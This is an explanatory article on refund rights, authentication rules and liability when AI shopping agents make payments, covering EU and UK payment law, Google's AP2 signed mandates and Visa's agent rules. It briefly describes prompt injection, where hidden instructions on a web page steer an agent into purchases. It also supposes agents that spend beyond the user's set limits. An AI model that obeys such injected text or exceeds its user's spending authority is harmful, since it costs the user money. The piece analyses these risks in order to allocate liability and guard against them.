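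The British law firm Pinsent Masons describes the same uncertainty in *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*. If a user gives an agent a budget of 100 pounds a month, she has not specifically authorised any single purchase, so it is less clear which purchases are unauthorised. The firm suggests that regulators could assess authorisation in two stages, first asking whether the user gave the agent authority at all and then whether each purchase stayed within her limits. The company that deploys the agent might take some responsibility for the second stage.

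A refund claim for an error within limits fails at the first step because the user consented to purchases of that kind, and a claim for an approved error is weaker still. Article 76 does, however, let a payer recover an authorised payment made by or through the payee, which generally includes card purchases, if her authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. Suppose she tells an agent to reorder printer ink, which normally costs her 30 euros, and it pays 180 euros. She might get the full amount back if she asks within eight weeks, though the issuer can require her to prove that the price was unexpected. Article 76 does not help a buyer who receives the wrong shoes at the price she expected to pay.

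### What a signed mandate proves

When a user denies having authorised a payment, Article 72, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions*, requires the payment service provider, such as a bank, to prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded, entered in the accounts and free of technical faults. Under the article's second paragraph, a record that someone used a card or other payment instrument does not necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment.

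The rule distinguishes authentication, which checks the user's identity, from authorisation, which is the user's consent to the payment. A thief who has the user's phone and PIN can pass the identity check without the user's consent.

The same reasoning should apply to a signed mandate. A valid signature shows that someone used the user's key to sign a particular text, but not who was holding the phone. How much else it proves depends on what the text contains:

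- If the user signed a final cart with the shoes, the shop and the price of 120 euros, the mandate is strong evidence that she consented to that payment.
- If she signed only "running shoes, under 150 euros", the issuer also has to show that the purchase fell within those terms.
- If the agent paid 160 euros, the mandate becomes evidence for the user, provided that she or her issuer can get hold of it.

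PSD2 may also bring some agent providers into the refund system directly. A company that starts payments from a customer's account at another bank is normally a payment initiation service provider and needs authorisation. Article 72 requires it to prove that its part of the payment worked. The customer's bank still refunds her, and can recover the money from the company if the company was at fault. An agent provider that only passes a card token to a shop is probably not a payment initiation service provider.

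### Approving a purchase before anyone has chosen it

Article 97 requires strong customer authentication (SCA) when a payer initiates an electronic payment. She must provide at least two independent elements from three categories: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as a phone), and something she is (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the authentication must also link to a specific amount and payee, which the EU's technical standards call dynamic linking. The payer must see both details, and the resulting code works only for that amount and payee. If the shop raises the price from 120 to 121 euros after she has approved it, the code is invalid.

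Linking the user's approval to a specific amount and payee works when she approves the final cart. But if she approves "running shoes, up to 130 euros" on Monday and the agent finds a pair eight days later, her approval can't be linked to either, because the exact price and the shop weren't known on Monday. The standards let a payer approve a batch of payments at once, but she has to approve the total and the named payees. The agent also can't provide a fingerprint to authenticate the payment when it buys the shoes.

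Banks and merchants therefore look for ways to skip the check at the time of purchase. The standards allow several exemptions, and Article 97 does not cover payments that the merchant initiates.

| Route | Main condition | Would it cover the 120-euro shoes? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted beneficiary | The user has already put the shop on a list with her issuer | Only at a listed shop |
| Low value | The payment is 30 euros or less, with caps on repeated use | No |
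| Low fraud risk | The issuer or acquirer has a low fraud rate and sees nothing unusual; the maximum is 100, 250 or 500 euros, depending on that rate | Possibly, though an agent's device and location may look unusual |
| Recurring payment | The same amount goes to the same payee each time | No |
| Merchant-initiated payment | The user authenticates once, when she gives the merchant a mandate for later charges | Only with a merchant she has already dealt with |

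Agentic Payment Research's *Regulation and Compliance* (2026), an unsigned survey of the rules, treats the merchant-initiated route as the most defensible analysis of agent mandates. Agent payments fit this category as awkwardly as they fit the card networks' own categories. The agent provider could solve the problem by becoming the merchant, charging the user's card and then paying the shop, but a British user can then lose an important protection, as the discussion of section 75 below shows. Freshfields (2026) notes that payment firms must also work out how to verify an agent and whether they can ensure that its payments match the payer's instructions. Visa has nevertheless run live agent transactions in Europe, so the rules do not block such payments entirely.

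Under Article 74, a payer whose provider did not require strong customer authentication (SCA) bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment, even if she was grossly negligent, unless she acted fraudulently. A merchant or acquirer that fails to accept SCA must compensate the issuer. A user is therefore well protected if criminals hijack an agent that pays without SCA. The rule helps her less if the agent exceeds its limits, because she must still establish that the payment was unauthorised.

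### Fourteen days to change one's mind

For many bad purchases, the most useful European right is the right to withdraw, which is separate from payment law. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, consumers can withdraw from most purchases made at a distance within 14 days, without giving a reason. For goods, the period starts on delivery. Britain's Consumer Contracts Regulations of 2013 contain a similar right. If an agent orders the wrong shoes, a European consumer can usually return them whatever the shop's returns policy is, while an American consumer depends on that policy.

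Suppose an agent buys road shoes for 120 euros when the user wanted trail shoes, and pays 15 euros for express delivery when standard delivery cost 5. The user tells the shop within 14 days that she is withdrawing and posts the shoes back within another 14. The shop must refund 125 euros, the price plus standard delivery, but it may wait until it has the shoes or proof that she sent them. If the return costs her 6 euros, the agent's mistake costs her 16 euros in total. She can withdraw without proving what she told the agent, whether or not she approved the cart herself. The shop did nothing wrong, but it loses the sale and has to handle the return.

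If she runs in the shoes before sending them back, the shop can deduct the loss in value. The right does not cover custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly, or hygiene products after the buyer has broken the seal. It also applies only to purchases from a trader, so if an agent searching for the lowest price buys from a private seller on a second-hand site, its user could lose the right without noticing.

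Travel and events are the main exceptions to the withdrawal right. Article 16 of the directive excludes accommodation, car rental, catering and leisure services booked for a specific date or period. Passenger transport is exempt from most of the directive, including the withdrawal right. These exceptions protect businesses such as hotels and concert halls, which may not be able to resell a room or seat that a customer gives up shortly before the date. Booking through an intermediary doesn't necessarily give the buyer the right to withdraw. In its 2022 *CTS Eventim* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a buyer could not withdraw from the purchase of a concert ticket sold by an agency if the organiser would bear the financial risk.

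Suppose the user asks for a flight to Lisbon on Saturday for under 250 euros, because she has a wedding there at four in the afternoon. The agent books a 240-euro ticket that lands at ten in the evening. The flight satisfies every recorded instruction, but she would miss the wedding. She consented to the payment, so the bank owes her nothing under Article 73. She also cannot withdraw from the purchase. EU air passenger law covers cancellations, refused boarding and long delays, but this flight may well leave on time. She is left with whatever refund the fare conditions allow and a claim against the agent provider.

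The user could also rely on the order-button rule in Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, which does apply to passenger transport. An online trader must make sure that the consumer expressly acknowledges the obligation to pay when she places the order, usually with a button labelled "order with obligation to pay". If the trader doesn't, the consumer is not bound. When an agent buys through a data connection, there may be no button, and the user doesn't press one, so she could claim that she never acknowledged the obligation. The airline could answer that her agent acknowledged it for her, or that she did so herself when she set up the mandate. The airline's answer seems more natural, but the rule is meant to make a person stop and notice that she is about to pay, and buying through an agent defeats that purpose.

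A claim against the provider has a firmer basis than in the United States, at least on paper. EU law requires digital services to be fit for their normal purpose, and Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to perform services with reasonable care and skill. The EU remedies mainly let the consumer have the service repaired, pay a lower price or end the contract, while compensation for the lost 240 euros depends on national law. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, include software, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not a wasted airfare.

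### British refunds and section 75

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 implement the PSD2 rules in British law. Regulation 67 covers consent, regulation 75 the burden of proof, regulation 76 refunds and regulation 100 strong authentication. A consumer bears at most 35 pounds of the loss from a stolen card. A customer whose bank refuses a refund can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it, so customers can resolve disputes over small purchases without suing.

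Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also gives credit card users the same claim against the card issuer as against the merchant if the merchant misrepresents something or breaks the contract. The item must have a cash price of more than 100 pounds and no more than 30,000. These limits apply to each item, so two pairs of shoes at 60 pounds each do not qualify. The cardholder need only have paid part of the price by credit card, and unlike a chargeback, the claim does not depend on network deadlines or reason codes.

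Like the American rule on claims against card issuers, section 75 makes the issuer liable only for the merchant's failings. It therefore helps a user whose agent pays a shop that never delivers, but not one whose agent orders the wrong shoes or books the Lisbon flight.

Section 75 also requires a link between the cardholder, the issuer and the supplier. In *Office of Fair Trading v Lloyds TSB* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that the link survives when the merchant takes card payments through a separate acquirer, as nearly all merchants do. But an intermediary between the buyer and the seller can break the link. In *Steiner v National Westminster Bank* (2022), the High Court found that section 75 did not apply where timeshare buyers had used their card to pay a trustee instead of the seller.

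Whether an agent provider breaks the link should therefore depend on where the card payment goes:

- If the agent hands a token to the shop and the shop charges the card, the link is intact. The provider only helped to place the order.
- If the provider charges the card and then pays the shop, the issuer has financed a payment to the provider, and the user may have no claim over the shop's failings.
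- If the provider buys the shoes and resells them, it is the supplier, and the user can claim against the issuer for the provider's own breach.
- If the user loads money from her credit card into a wallet and the agent spends it later, the link to the shop is probably broken.

A card issuer might be liable for the agent's mistakes. Section 75 covers services as well as goods, so a user who paid 200 pounds by credit card for a year of an agent service could argue that the provider failed to use reasonable care and claim her loss from the issuer. This argument is speculative, and the user would need to prove that the provider was careless. A monthly fee of 20 pounds would probably fall below Section 75's minimum price.

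Bank transfers have neither chargeback nor section 75 protection. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many customers who were tricked by scammers into making a transfer, up to 85,000 pounds per claim. That scheme is for fraud and would not cover an agent's mistake. Pinsent Masons expects that regulators will have to extend it to cases where a criminal manipulates the agent instead of the customer.

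### The EU's replacement for PSD2

A new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) and a third Payment Services Directive (PSD3) will replace PSD2. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position at the end of October 2026, and the European Parliament's economic affairs committee has since backed the package. The full Parliament is provisionally scheduled to vote on 14 December 2026. If it approves the text and the text is published in early 2027, the main refund rules will take effect between November 2028 and January 2029. Until then, PSD2 governs agent purchases.

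The Commission proposed the PSD3/PSR package in June 2023, before any of the main agent payment schemes existed. Neither The Paypers nor Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) lists a rule on AI agents among the package's main changes. Its best-known new right is a refund for consumers manipulated by a fraudster posing as their bank. That right does not fit well when a hidden instruction on a web page misleads an agent, because nobody manipulated the consumer. She might still be able to show that the payment was unauthorised.

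Two more general provisions could matter to agent providers, both in the introductory recitals of the compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Technical companies that support strong authentication would be liable, up to the amount of the transaction, if they failed to support it. They would also need an outsourcing contract with the payment firm if they provide and verify the authentication themselves. This might cover an agent provider that asks for the user's fingerprint on the bank's behalf.

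The other provision can exclude from the regulation payments made through a commercial agent who negotiates or concludes purchases for only the buyer or only the seller. A provider of AI agents that handles its users' money might claim this exclusion, and the regulation's refund rules would then not cover those payments. A platform that acts for both sides without leaving them real freedom to negotiate could not claim it. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, is to write guidelines on when the exclusion applies.

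### What the regulators have said

As of April 2026, Agentic Payment Research had found no guidance from the European Banking Authority on AI agents.

British authorities have been more active, though they have mostly asked questions. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises payment firms, committed to considering "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments", as Payment Expert (2026) reported. In June, in *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) named consent for multiple transactions and liability for erroneous ones among the biggest issues that AI agents raise for payments. She thought it unlikely that a human could realistically approve everything an agent does.

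The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) followed in July. It acknowledges that the 2017 regulations predate AI agents and asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The government has committed to revoking the statutory rules on strong authentication so that the FCA can write more flexible ones. It also plans to give payment initiation companies a legal right to lodge a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of payments. A bank that holds the mandate could in principle refuse a payment that exceeds the mandate's limit, which would make a breach much easier to prevent or prove.

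Pinsent Masons reported that a Treasury plan published the same month ranked a "trust framework" for agent payments as a high priority. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA said in October that it would develop such a framework with industry and AI companies, covering an agent's identity, its delegated authority, accountability and execution. The FCA's chief executive told Parliament that month that he was not seeking new powers over AI for now.

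The FCA followed this on 25 November with guidance for companies that plan to offer agents in financial services. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is most concerned about agents that start transactions and move money. It warned that some products may need authorisation at launch, and others could need it later as they develop.

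## Google's Agent Payments Protocol and its signed mandates

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025 with support from more than 60 companies, including Mastercard, American Express, PayPal and Coinbase. Stavan Parikh, Google's vice-president of payments, said the goal was to "capture the intent of the buyer" when an agent represents a user who is not present (Axios, *Google's new plan to build trust in AI agents as personal shoppers*, 2025).

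AP2 is an open specification that any company can implement. It defines the records that agents, shops and payment companies exchange during a purchase, and the checks that each must run, but it does not move money. If the user pays by card, the payment still travels over the card network, and the network's rules and payment law still determine who bears a loss. AP2 therefore specifies in great detail how to prove what a user authorised, but covers refunds in much less detail.

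### The three mandates of version 0.1

The protocol's mandates depend on digital signatures. The signer uses a private key, often stored in a secure part of a phone, to sign the text, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes a single character of the text after signing, the check fails.

The first version of AP2 has three mandates:

| Mandate | Who drafts it | Who signs it | Main contents | Who receives it |
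|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Mandate | The merchant | The merchant, then the user | The exact goods, price, delivery address and payment method, plus any refund conditions | The merchant |
| Intent Mandate | The shopping agent | The user | The type of product or specific items, the permitted payment methods, the agent's restatement of the request, and an expiry time | The merchant |
| Payment Mandate | The shopping agent | The user, who confirms it on her device | A signal that an agent took part and whether the user was present | The network and the issuer |

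The Cart Mandate is for purchases made while the user is present. The merchant first signs the cart, which commits it to supplying the listed goods at the listed price. The agent then shows the cart to the user, who approves it with a fingerprint or similar check. The merchant keeps the resulting mandate as evidence in case the user later disputes the payment.

The specification's sample cart contains one pair of Nike trainers for 120 dollars. Only the merchant has signed this cart. The user's authorisation is attached to the Payment Mandate, which gives the order number and the total but doesn't name the shoes. Anyone judging a dispute would need both records to find out what the user had agreed to buy.

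The Intent Mandate is for human-not-present purchases. Before the user leaves, the agent restates its understanding of her request, and she signs that restatement. Version 0.1 describes this procedure, but the roadmap limits that version's support to human-present purchases and leaves human-not-present ones to a later version.

The other two mandates go to the merchant, but the issuer has to decide whether to approve the payment, so the protocol gives the issuer a separate Payment Mandate. The issuer always learns that an agent was involved. It sees what was bought or what the user instructed only if the network's contracts require it and the user consents.

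### Two concert tickets for 1,000 dollars

The specification gives an example of an unattended purchase. A user asks her agent to buy two tickets for a July concert in Las Vegas as soon as a particular seller releases them. Her budget is 1,000 dollars, and she wants to be as close to the main stage as possible. She signs these instructions as an Intent Mandate, which the agent later presents to the seller.

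Suppose the seller has three kinds of seats that fit the request, at 600, 800 and 960 dollars a pair, with the most expensive nearest the stage. The seller can reply that the mandate isn't specific enough and ask the agent to bring the user back. The user then sees the three options, picks one and signs a Cart Mandate, which gives the seller evidence that she knew exactly what she was buying.

The specification also allows the seller to fill the order without asking, using the cheapest tickets that meet the criteria, which here are the 600-dollar pair.

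The user may well be unhappy with those seats, and she could argue that the 960-dollar pair was within her budget and closer to the stage, so the seller ignored a signed instruction. The seller could answer that "as close as possible" sets no minimum, and that a buyer who cared about exact seats should have been more precise. The purchase is somewhere between a limit breach and an error within limits, and checking the signature wouldn't show which it is.

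The seller thus judges whether the request is clear enough, even though it profits from the sale. According to the specification, merchants will weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers. That might work for shoes, but buyers often cannot return concert tickets, so a ticket seller has less reason to check. But bringing the user back can also hurt her, because the tickets may sell out before she looks at her phone.

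The mandate also shows the seller how much the shopper is willing to pay. In another example from version 0.1, a shopper wants a jacket in green and tells the agent she would pay up to 20% more for it. The merchant's software reads this, finds or orders a green jacket, and offers it at a higher price. Some shoppers would be glad to get the jacket, but people bargaining for themselves rarely start by revealing their maximum.

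### Open and closed mandates in version 0.2

In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which added support for human-not-present payments, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. This version replaces the Cart and Intent Mandates with a single Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The Payment Mandate now covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card.

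Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed one covers a specific purchase. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly. If she will be absent, she signs the open ones beforehand and the agent signs the closed ones for her.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also assigns responsibilities to five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, the credential provider and the trusted surface. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's card details. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user the terms and obtains her consent. It must run without a language model so that the agent cannot alter what she sees.

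For example, a user might want one of two models of running shoe for no more than 130 dollars:

1. On Monday the agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate that lists two item numbers and two shops, and an open Payment Mandate with a ceiling of 130 dollars. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. The trusted surface shows her the terms. She approves them with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
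3. Eight days later one of the shops cuts its price to 120 dollars. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed description of the order.
4. The agent drafts closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own private key.
5. The credential provider checks that 120 dollars is below the ceiling and that the payee is on the list. It then releases a payment token for this purchase.
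6. The shop checks that the item is on the user's list and that the order is the one it signed.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

Hashes link these records. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and it changes completely if anyone alters the data. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the shop's signed order, so a thief who copies the payment approval cannot use it for a different order, such as one for a television. The agent's key also prevents misuse, because nobody can use an open mandate without signing with the matching private key.

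If the price were 140 dollars, the credential provider would have to refuse the payment. If the shop couldn't tell whether an order met one of the limits, it could return an error that brings the user back to decide. These checks are probably the most valuable part of AP2 for users, since preventing a breach is much better than arguing about it afterwards. They depend on every company running them properly, and version 0.2 requires companies to run them in ordinary code, without a language model.

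### What the limits can express

Version 0.2 of AP2 states limits in a form that software can check, which makes them much less flexible than ordinary language. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists only two kinds of limit for the Checkout Mandate: the shops the agent may use, and the items and quantities it may buy. The Payment Mandate has eight, including a price range, a total budget, a time window and a rule for repeat purchases.

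None of these can express "as close to the main stage as possible". The agent would have to turn the request into a list of acceptable ticket numbers, which may not exist until the tickets go on sale. Companies can define new kinds of limit if they also specify how to check them. A shop that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed, which is safe for the user but may prevent her agent from buying there while she is away.

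The protocol's documentation defines the price ceiling in cents, but its first example sets the ceiling at 100.50, which looks like dollars. A live system that confused the two could treat a $130 limit as $1.30 or $13,000.

Version 0.2 also moves the spending limit to the Payment Mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the processor and possibly the network. The merchant receives only the Checkout Mandate, unless it also has one of those roles. This protects the user's bargaining position, because the ticket seller no longer learns that she would pay 1,000 dollars.

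However, it may weaken her legal position in the United States, because a merchant that never sees her limit can more easily rely on the agent's apparent authority. The credential provider should stop an excessive payment, but if it doesn't, the merchant has a fairly good defence.

Repeat orders are another weak point. An open mandate normally covers one purchase, and the shopping agent must not use it again unless it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt was rejected. The credential provider, the network and the processor may reject a second use, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If a faulty agent ordered the same pair of shoes twice, the records would at least show that both orders relied on the same mandate.

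### Who signs for the user

The shopping agent drafts the terms that the user signs, both for unattended purchases and for those she approves herself. Version 0.2 does not specify how the agent determines what she wants. The trusted surface displays the draft but has no access to her original request.

The agent provider may also run the trusted surface, for example as an ordinary confirmation page in its own app. A bank's app, a digital wallet or a phone's operating system could serve as the surface instead. Who runs it matters because AP2 allows two ways of establishing that the user agreed.

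A "user credential" is a digital credential that an outside organisation, such as the user's bank, issues to her. The trusted surface uses it to sign each mandate after she consents. Shops and payment companies rely on the organisation that issued the credential, and she can use it with many agents.

With a "trusted agent provider", there is no such credential. The provider obtains the user's consent on its own screen and signs the mandate with its own key. Shops and payment companies accept the signature because the provider is on their list of trusted companies. The documentation's sample open mandates work this way and are signed with the agent provider's key.

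A mandate of this second kind proves only that the provider vouched for the buyer's consent. If she says she never saw the confirmation page, the mandate can't show otherwise, because the provider could have produced the same signature without her. AP2 forbids signing without her consent and requires the provider to keep the signing key away from the agent. But the provider is the company she is most likely to blame for a bad purchase, so an issuer would have good reason to ask for further evidence, such as a login record.

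A user credential avoids this conflict of interest, but someone has to issue it. Version 0.1 left open who should vouch for the keys and suggested issuers, payment networks and governments, among others. A bank seems a natural choice, because it has already checked its customer's identity and will receive her complaint if something goes wrong.

### Checking the records in a dispute

Version 0.2 sets out five checks for a dispute. For the 120-dollar shoes, they would go as follows:

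1. Verify the Checkout Mandate by the rules that the merchant should have followed at the time of purchase. This means checking the signatures, confirming that the closed mandate fits the open one, and confirming that the shop and the item satisfy the user's limits.
2. Recalculate the hash of the shop's signed order from the order itself, without relying on the hash in the record.
3. Check that the Checkout Receipt refers to this closed Checkout Mandate. A receipt for another pair of shoes would have a different hash.
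4. Verify the Payment Mandate by the payment processor's rules, using the order's hash to confirm that the payment was for these shoes.
5. Check that the Payment Receipt refers to this closed Payment Mandate.

Once all five checks succeed, the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute of what the user and each company saw, but the specification doesn't determine who wins.

The procedure works best when the agent has kept to its instructions. If the agent bought a pair that wasn't on the user's list and the shop accepted the order anyway, the first check fails. Read literally, the procedure then never allows the records to be used as evidence, even though the user badly needs them here. A sensible adjudicator would treat the failed check as evidence in the user's favour, since the shop should have rejected the order.

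Overspending raises the opposite problem, because an agent's 140-dollar purchase under a 130-dollar limit might pass all five checks. The fourth check refers to the processor's duties, which only require the payment token to fit the order. The rule that compares a payment with the user's limit is listed under the credential provider's duties. Anyone who read the two mandates side by side would notice the overspending, so this is probably a drafting gap that FIDO, which now develops the protocol, could easily fix.

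### What a valid chain of signatures proves

If the checks succeed, an adjudicator can be confident that someone used a particular key to sign particular terms and that nobody has altered them since. The adjudicator can also be confident that the merchant offered a specific item at a specific price and that the order was within the limits the checks covered. This would defeat a user's false claim that she never set up the purchase, at least if the signature came from her own credential and nobody else had her phone.

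The signatures can't show that the user understood the terms or that the agent drafted them correctly. Suppose she asks for trail shoes, but the agent misreads a product page and puts a road shoe called "Ridge 3" on the list of acceptable items. AP2 requires only a number and a title for each item, so the trusted surface may show her little more than "Ridge 3, one pair, up to 130 dollars". She signs, the agent buys the shoes a week later, and every check succeeds.

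The mistake in this example happened before anyone signed anything. It resembles an approved error, except that the user approved the wrong limits instead of the wrong cart. To prove the mistake, she would need her original request, which is in her conversation with the agent. AP2 treats the content of such conversations as private and keeps it out of the mandates in version 0.2. This protects privacy but leaves the best evidence of the agent's mistake with the agent provider.

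AP2 calls its evidence "non-repudiable", meaning that a signer cannot credibly deny having signed. A user who admits that she signed can still complain that the agent misled her or chose badly among the products she allowed, and her signature doesn't settle either complaint.

The documentation's list of frequently asked questions presents signed mandates as the answer to an agent that "hallucinates" and makes an incorrect purchase. The security chapter, however, claims only that the limits restrict the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent these attacks.

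The modest claim, that a mandate limits the user's losses, is more convincing. A manipulated agent with an ordinary card number could spend thousands of dollars anywhere, while one with the concert mandate could at worst waste 1,000 dollars on poor seats from the named seller. The user would still have to find someone to refund whatever the agent wasted.

### A liability table that names no payer

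Version 0.1 contains a table of six common failures, introduced as an outline of how liability "could be allocated". The table describes each failure and lists the relevant evidence, but does not name anyone who should pay. According to the accompanying text, every payment network will write its own liability contracts, and the table is a guide and not "a binding contract of any kind".

| Failure | Evidence that AP2 lists | What the table leaves undecided |
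|---|---|---|
| The user bought something and falsely claims fraud | The mandate she signed | Whether the network accepts a mandate as proof |
| The agent picks the wrong item and the user approves the cart | The signed cart, which shows the wrong item | Whether the agent provider owes her anything for the bad suggestion |
| The agent, acting alone, violates the Intent Mandate | The difference between the mandate and the cart | Whether the merchant, the issuer or the agent provider pays |
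| The merchant never delivers | The mandate and payment confirmation, with no proof of delivery | Little, since existing dispute rules cover this |
| A criminal takes over the user's account | Login and signing data | Whether the merchant or the issuer bears the fraud |
| An attacker alters the order in transit | The signatures, which should reveal the change | Who pays if the altered order goes through anyway |

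It seems fairly clear that a cart the user signed will usually count against her in a dispute, and that a cart contradicting her Intent Mandate should help her. But her right to a refund doesn't determine who pays it.

The principles before the table go a little further. Under them, accountability should stay close to existing rules and follow the cryptographic evidence. In the vast majority of cases, it should fall on a real-world party (the user, the merchant or the issuer). It should fall on an AI agent only if the agent got a "load bearing decision" wrong.

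The agent provider is missing from this list of parties. An AI agent has no money, so holding it accountable could only mean that the company behind it pays, but this isn't stated in the text. The text's only example of a wrong decision by an agent is an account takeover, in which a criminal misuses the agent. An agent that spends $120 despite a $100 limit seems a much clearer example. Even if a network agreed that the provider should pay, an ordinary chargeback cannot take money from it.

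The table also has no row for an error that stays within the user's limits. The 600-dollar concert tickets might be such an error, though the specification presents them as an acceptable way to fill the order. Under version 0.1, an adjudicator would decide whether the user approved the final cart and whether the merchant delivered what she requested. In an unattended purchase she never approves a final cart, and if her request was vague, it can be very hard to tell whether the merchant fulfilled it.

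The August 2026 documentation, still at version 0.2, no longer contained the table. Version 0.2 excludes the details of dispute resolution and any rules on how long companies must keep the records or how others can retrieve them.

### Who can produce the records

Version 0.2 lists the shopping agent and the merchant as parties that may be able to provide the Checkout Mandate and its receipt as evidence. It lists the shopping agent, the credential provider, the network and the payment processor for the Payment Mandate and its receipt. The user is on neither list and isn't one of the protocol's five roles.

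The issuer is also missing, unless it acts as the credential provider. This is a problem for card disputes, because the user complains to her issuer. If her agent bought the wrong shoes, the issuer needs the Checkout Mandate to see what she allowed. It would have to ask the merchant, which may lose 120 dollars if the record supports her, or the agent provider, which may be blamed.

A merchant has a strong incentive to submit a mandate that supports the payment. Version 0.1 explicitly lets merchants use mandates in representment, the stage at which they answer a chargeback. It gives the user no comparable way to attach a mandate to her first complaint. Mandates were supposed to protect both sides, but they could appear mainly when they help the merchant.

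The AP2 specification says that automated retrieval of the Checkout Mandate would be very useful, and suggests requesting it with the order's hash, which the Payment Mandate contains. An issuer with the Payment Mandate could then obtain the matching record without negotiating for it. But version 0.2 leaves the details for later, and neither the merchant nor the agent provider has to answer such a request.

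The user can't easily solve this by keeping her own copy. To recalculate a hash, an adjudicator needs the mandate in its original encoding and the data the agent chose to reveal. A screenshot of the confirmation page might persuade a bank employee, but it would fail the five checks. AP2 recommends that shopping agents let users manage their active mandates, but this doesn't give users a right to download the records of a finished purchase.

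A mandate may also be gone by the time a user disputes a payment. A European user has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and Visa usually allows 120 days for a dispute. AP2 sets no period for keeping mandates, so a company could delete them before either deadline without breaking the protocol. An agent provider might also go out of business in that time. Networks could fix this in their contracts by requiring companies to keep mandates for at least as long as a dispute is possible.

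### Google's case for leaving liability to the networks

Parikh told Future Nexus that AP2 adds accountability but won't change liability rules, which payment networks and banks still govern. This division makes sense because AP2 is meant to work with cards, bank transfers and stablecoins, which handle refunds very differently, so a single liability rule would be hard to write. Google also cannot change card networks' existing contracts with issuers and acquirers by publishing a specification, and neither Google nor the networks can override consumer law.

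Companies were probably also more willing to support a common record format than a rule that might cost them money. The protocol's stated aim is to give the networks evidence on which to base their own liability principles. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes open standards for secure logins, similarly expects structured, portable evidence of what users approved to improve dispute resolution. He is probably right about disputes that depend on a simple fact, such as whether a user permitted a certain shop.

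Leaving liability to the payment networks is a weakness because their rules were made for banks and merchants, and don't cover agent providers unless a network can bind them by contract. Google benefits from this gap because it offers shopping features through its own AI products, whether or not that influenced the design. Although the protocol cannot set liability, it could require agent providers to keep records, give them to users and answer complaints within a fixed period, but version 0.2 does not.

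It is also uncertain whether regulators and networks will accept mandates as evidence, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, which expects platforms to need separate agreements if mandates aren't sufficient proof of authority. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* asks who is liable under Regulation E, the US rule for debit cards, if an agent misinterprets an instruction. A mandate can help show that the agent misinterpreted the instruction, but the user may still bear the loss under Regulation E.

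### From Google to the FIDO Alliance

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance and no longer controls the protocol's future alone. On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop standards for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a compatible format for recording users' instructions. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, points out that the donation also helps Google stay closely involved in the field.

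The change could matter for disputes because members from Visa and Mastercard chair the FIDO Alliance group developing the payment specifications. Both companies write the dispute rules for their own networks, so they are well placed to make the mandates fit their procedures. They also have to keep banks and merchants satisfied, and it is less clear who represents users in the group.

AP2 may change considerably before it becomes a standard. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes it as an initial contribution that the group will evaluate and develop further. Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* reports that the alliance is still working on frameworks for agent purchases.

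There is little public evidence of how the mandates perform in practice. AP2's sample programs simulate the payment companies, so running them moves no money. The documentation directs shops to a separate checkout standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, for ordinary purchases inside Gemini and Google's AI search mode. It recommends adding AP2 if agents will buy in the user's absence. No bank, card network or court appears to have published a decision in a dispute that relied on an AP2 mandate.

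## Visa's rules for agent purchases

AP2 leaves liability to the payment networks, and Visa's rules now partly address it. Since April 2026, they have set duties for companies whose agents pay with Visa cards and made the cardholder responsible for what those agents do. Visa also runs the system that gives the agents their tokens, so it controls much of the evidence as well as the dispute procedure.

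### Enrolling a card with an agent

Visa Intelligent Commerce, which Visa announced in April 2025, works with credit, debit and prepaid cards that Visa can replace with a token. An agent provider must register with Visa and pass its security and certification checks before it can take real payments. Some providers connect through an "agent enabler", a company that deals with Visa on behalf of several providers.

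Suppose a user wants her agent to buy running shoes for no more than 130 dollars. Visa's developer documentation implies roughly these steps:

1. She enters her card details in the agent's app.
2. The agent provider asks Visa for an agentic token. Visa returns one, and the provider keeps the token instead of the card number.
3. Her issuer may check who she is, for example with a code by text message, an approval in its banking app or a phone call.
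4. She creates a passkey, a login key that she unlocks with a fingerprint or similar check, and Visa ties it to her phone.
5. The provider records her purchase instruction, and she consents to it with the passkey.
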